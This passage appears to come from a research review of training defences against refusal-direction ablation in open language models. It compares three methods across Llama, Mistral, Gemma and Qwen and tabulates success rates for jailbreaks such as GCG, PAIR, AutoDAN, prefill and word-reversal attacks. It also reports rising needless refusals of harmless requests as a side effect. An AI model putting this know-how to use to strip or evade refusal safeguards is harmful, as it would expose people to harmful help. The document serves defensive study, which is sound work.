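| GCG | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
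| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| Human-written templates | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
| Ablating the refusal direction | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |
| Compliance on XSTest | 97.2% → 97.6% | 92.4% → 88.4% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

After training with ablation, Llama-3 8B gave harmful help under ablation only slightly more often than with no attack. Ablation still had a clear effect on Mistral and Gemma, but it failed on about four in five requests. Ordinary training on the same refusals, without ablation, left ablation's success rate at 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2% in the three models, so extra refusal examples alone don't explain the improvement.

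The training added few needless refusals. Compliance on XSTest fell by four points in Mistral and hardly changed in the other two models. On 5,700 ordinary exam questions, the trained models refused no more than six.

Ablating the original refusal direction still changed the trained Llama model's wording. The model often opened in a friendly tone, then declined or explained why the request was harmful. Removing the usual refusal opening therefore doesn't necessarily lead to harmful help in this model. In the examples of suffixes that still succeeded, the model answered in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that their harmless examples, mostly standard English instructions, didn't produce a direction that covers such cases.

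These results warrant caution because the paper doesn't specify whether the final ablation test used the direction from before training or a new one. Coalson and Hong also left the method out of their comparison because they found no official code and couldn't reliably reproduce the results.

### Random ablation

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate the refusal direction once and keep it fixed. During training, they select each layer with probability p, then select each token within those layers with the same probability, and ablate the direction there. With p = 0.5, they ablate it at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token. They also start some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, after which the model has to refuse.

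Unlike Yu and colleagues, they report separate results for ablating the original direction and for ablating the trained model's own direction. The table below shows their results for Llama-3 8B with different values of p. Needless refusals are the share of 200 harmless requests that the model refused.

| p | Ablating the original direction | Ablating the trained model's own direction | GCG | Needless refusals |
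|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, ablating the original direction mostly fails, but ablating the new one still succeeds 73.5% of the time. Training seems to have moved refusal to another direction instead of adding a reliable backup. A researcher who tested only the original direction would wrongly conclude that the model no longer had a single point of failure. At p = 0.5, ablating either direction alone usually fails.

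The same thing happened in Llama-2 7B even at p = 0.5. Before training, ablating its refusal direction succeeded on 90.4% of requests. After training, ablating the original direction succeeded on none, but ablating the new direction succeeded on 36.9%.

More ablation also increased needless refusals, from 20.0% without ablation to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1. The best setting therefore gives up some resistance to attacks to limit needless refusals.

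Xie and colleagues report that, at their chosen setting, attack success rates on Llama-3 8B fell from 24% to 2% for GCG, from 87.1% to 0.2% for an attack that hides requests in code, and from 86.8% to 0.4% for prefill attacks. Results on other models were mixed. On Mistral 7B, the code attack still succeeded on 73.5% of requests, down from 86.5%.

In a version trained without the harmful answer openings, ablating either direction succeeded on at most 0.2% of requests, but prefill attacks succeeded on 83.7%. Protecting a model against losing the refusal direction therefore doesn't protect it when the attacker writes the start of the answer. This fits the earlier evidence that prefill attacks don't need to lower the refusal direction in the prompt.

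Xie and colleagues' choice of a fixed direction conflicts with Yu and colleagues' findings. When Xie and colleagues instead recalculated the direction during training, ablating the trained model's own direction still succeeded 75.8% of the time. They suggest that the recalculated directions were unstable and often failed the ablation and addition tests. The two papers also differ in other training details, so comparing them doesn't show which choice is better.

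### Fail-closed training

Removing one direction in training leaves the model free to concentrate refusal in a different one. Coalson and Hong try to prevent this by removing every direction they have found so far. Their fail-closed training repeats three steps ten times:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the list, and ablate the whole space spanned by the listed directions at every layer and token.
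3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under that ablation, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

They tested the models with six text attacks and two kinds of ablation. The mean-based direction in the table is the usual difference in means, and the gradient-based one comes from Wollschläger and colleagues' search method. The last column gives refusals of 50 harmless XSTest requests.

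| Model | Average success of six attacks | Ablating the mean-based direction | Ablating the gradient-based direction | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 66.5% → 1.5% | 63.5% → 0.0% | 28% → 54% |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 92.0% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 17.0% | 2% → 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 91.0% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 1.5% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 60.0% → 0.0% | 44.0% → 0.0% | 0% → 24% |
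| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | Not reported | Not reported | 6% → 4% |

Coalson and Hong describe the side effects as minimal. That is fair for everyday instructions, where compliance fell by no more than two points, but harder to defend for harmless requests that sound dangerous. After training, Llama-2 refused about half of those requests, and Gemma 2 9B refused nearly a quarter, up from none.

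They also tested Xie and colleagues' method and got less favourable results than the original paper. In Llama-3 8B, ablating the mean-based direction succeeded on 16.0% of requests, and ablating the gradient-based one succeeded on 37.5%. The model refused 30% of the XSTest requests. Competing researchers ran this test, but its higher figures show how much the method's apparent robustness depends on the directions and requests chosen.

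### Partial suppression by attacks

Coalson and Hong tested each of the ten directions from training Llama-3 8B separately. Adding any one of three of them to harmless requests cut compliance below 10%, so each of those three can trigger refusal on its own. Ablating all ten raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When they repeated the training but ablated only the latest direction each time, ablating all ten afterward raised harmful answers to 97%.

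The last round of training teaches the model to refuse with all ten directions removed, which makes the 1% result less surprising. The result still means the model has some other way to refuse. Ablating one gradient-based direction succeeded on 17.0% of requests, so that direction must capture something the ten don't. Lowering every known refusal direction therefore may not lower every refusal signal.

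Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, with cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. Text attacks reduced these similarities by 10% to 58%. GCG lowered all five by 10% to 15%. PAIR and AutoDAN cut the first two by more than half, which brings them close to the harmless level, but lowered the other three by only 25% to 45%, which would leave them at roughly 0.04 to 0.06.

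On this model, training cut GCG's success rate from 17.5% to 1.0%, and PAIR's by a similar amount. If the model refuses whenever any one refusal direction is high, that would explain why these attacks now fail, since some directions stay well above their values on harmless prompts. But the measurements don't prove that the remaining directions cause the refusals. To test that, researchers could ablate those directions during an attack and see whether the attack then succeeds.

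Prefill attacks again produced different results from text attacks. Of the five models, the trained Llama-3 8B had the lowest average success rate for text attacks, but prefill attacks still succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests to it. They succeeded on no more than 5.5% of requests to the two Gemma models and Qwen.

Coalson and Hong also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned on answers that open with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. An attack that reverses the word order of a request succeeded on 82% of requests and reduced the model's activation along its refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction cut success to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. This random control, which Yu and colleagues' restoration test lacked, makes the result good evidence that the attack on this model depended on a low refusal signal.

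After fail-closed training, the same attack still succeeded on 43 of 200 requests (21.5%) to Gemma 2 9B. Researchers could use these results to test the "any" rule in a real model. If the rule holds, the attack should have lowered every active refusal signal on those 43 requests and left at least one high on the other 157.
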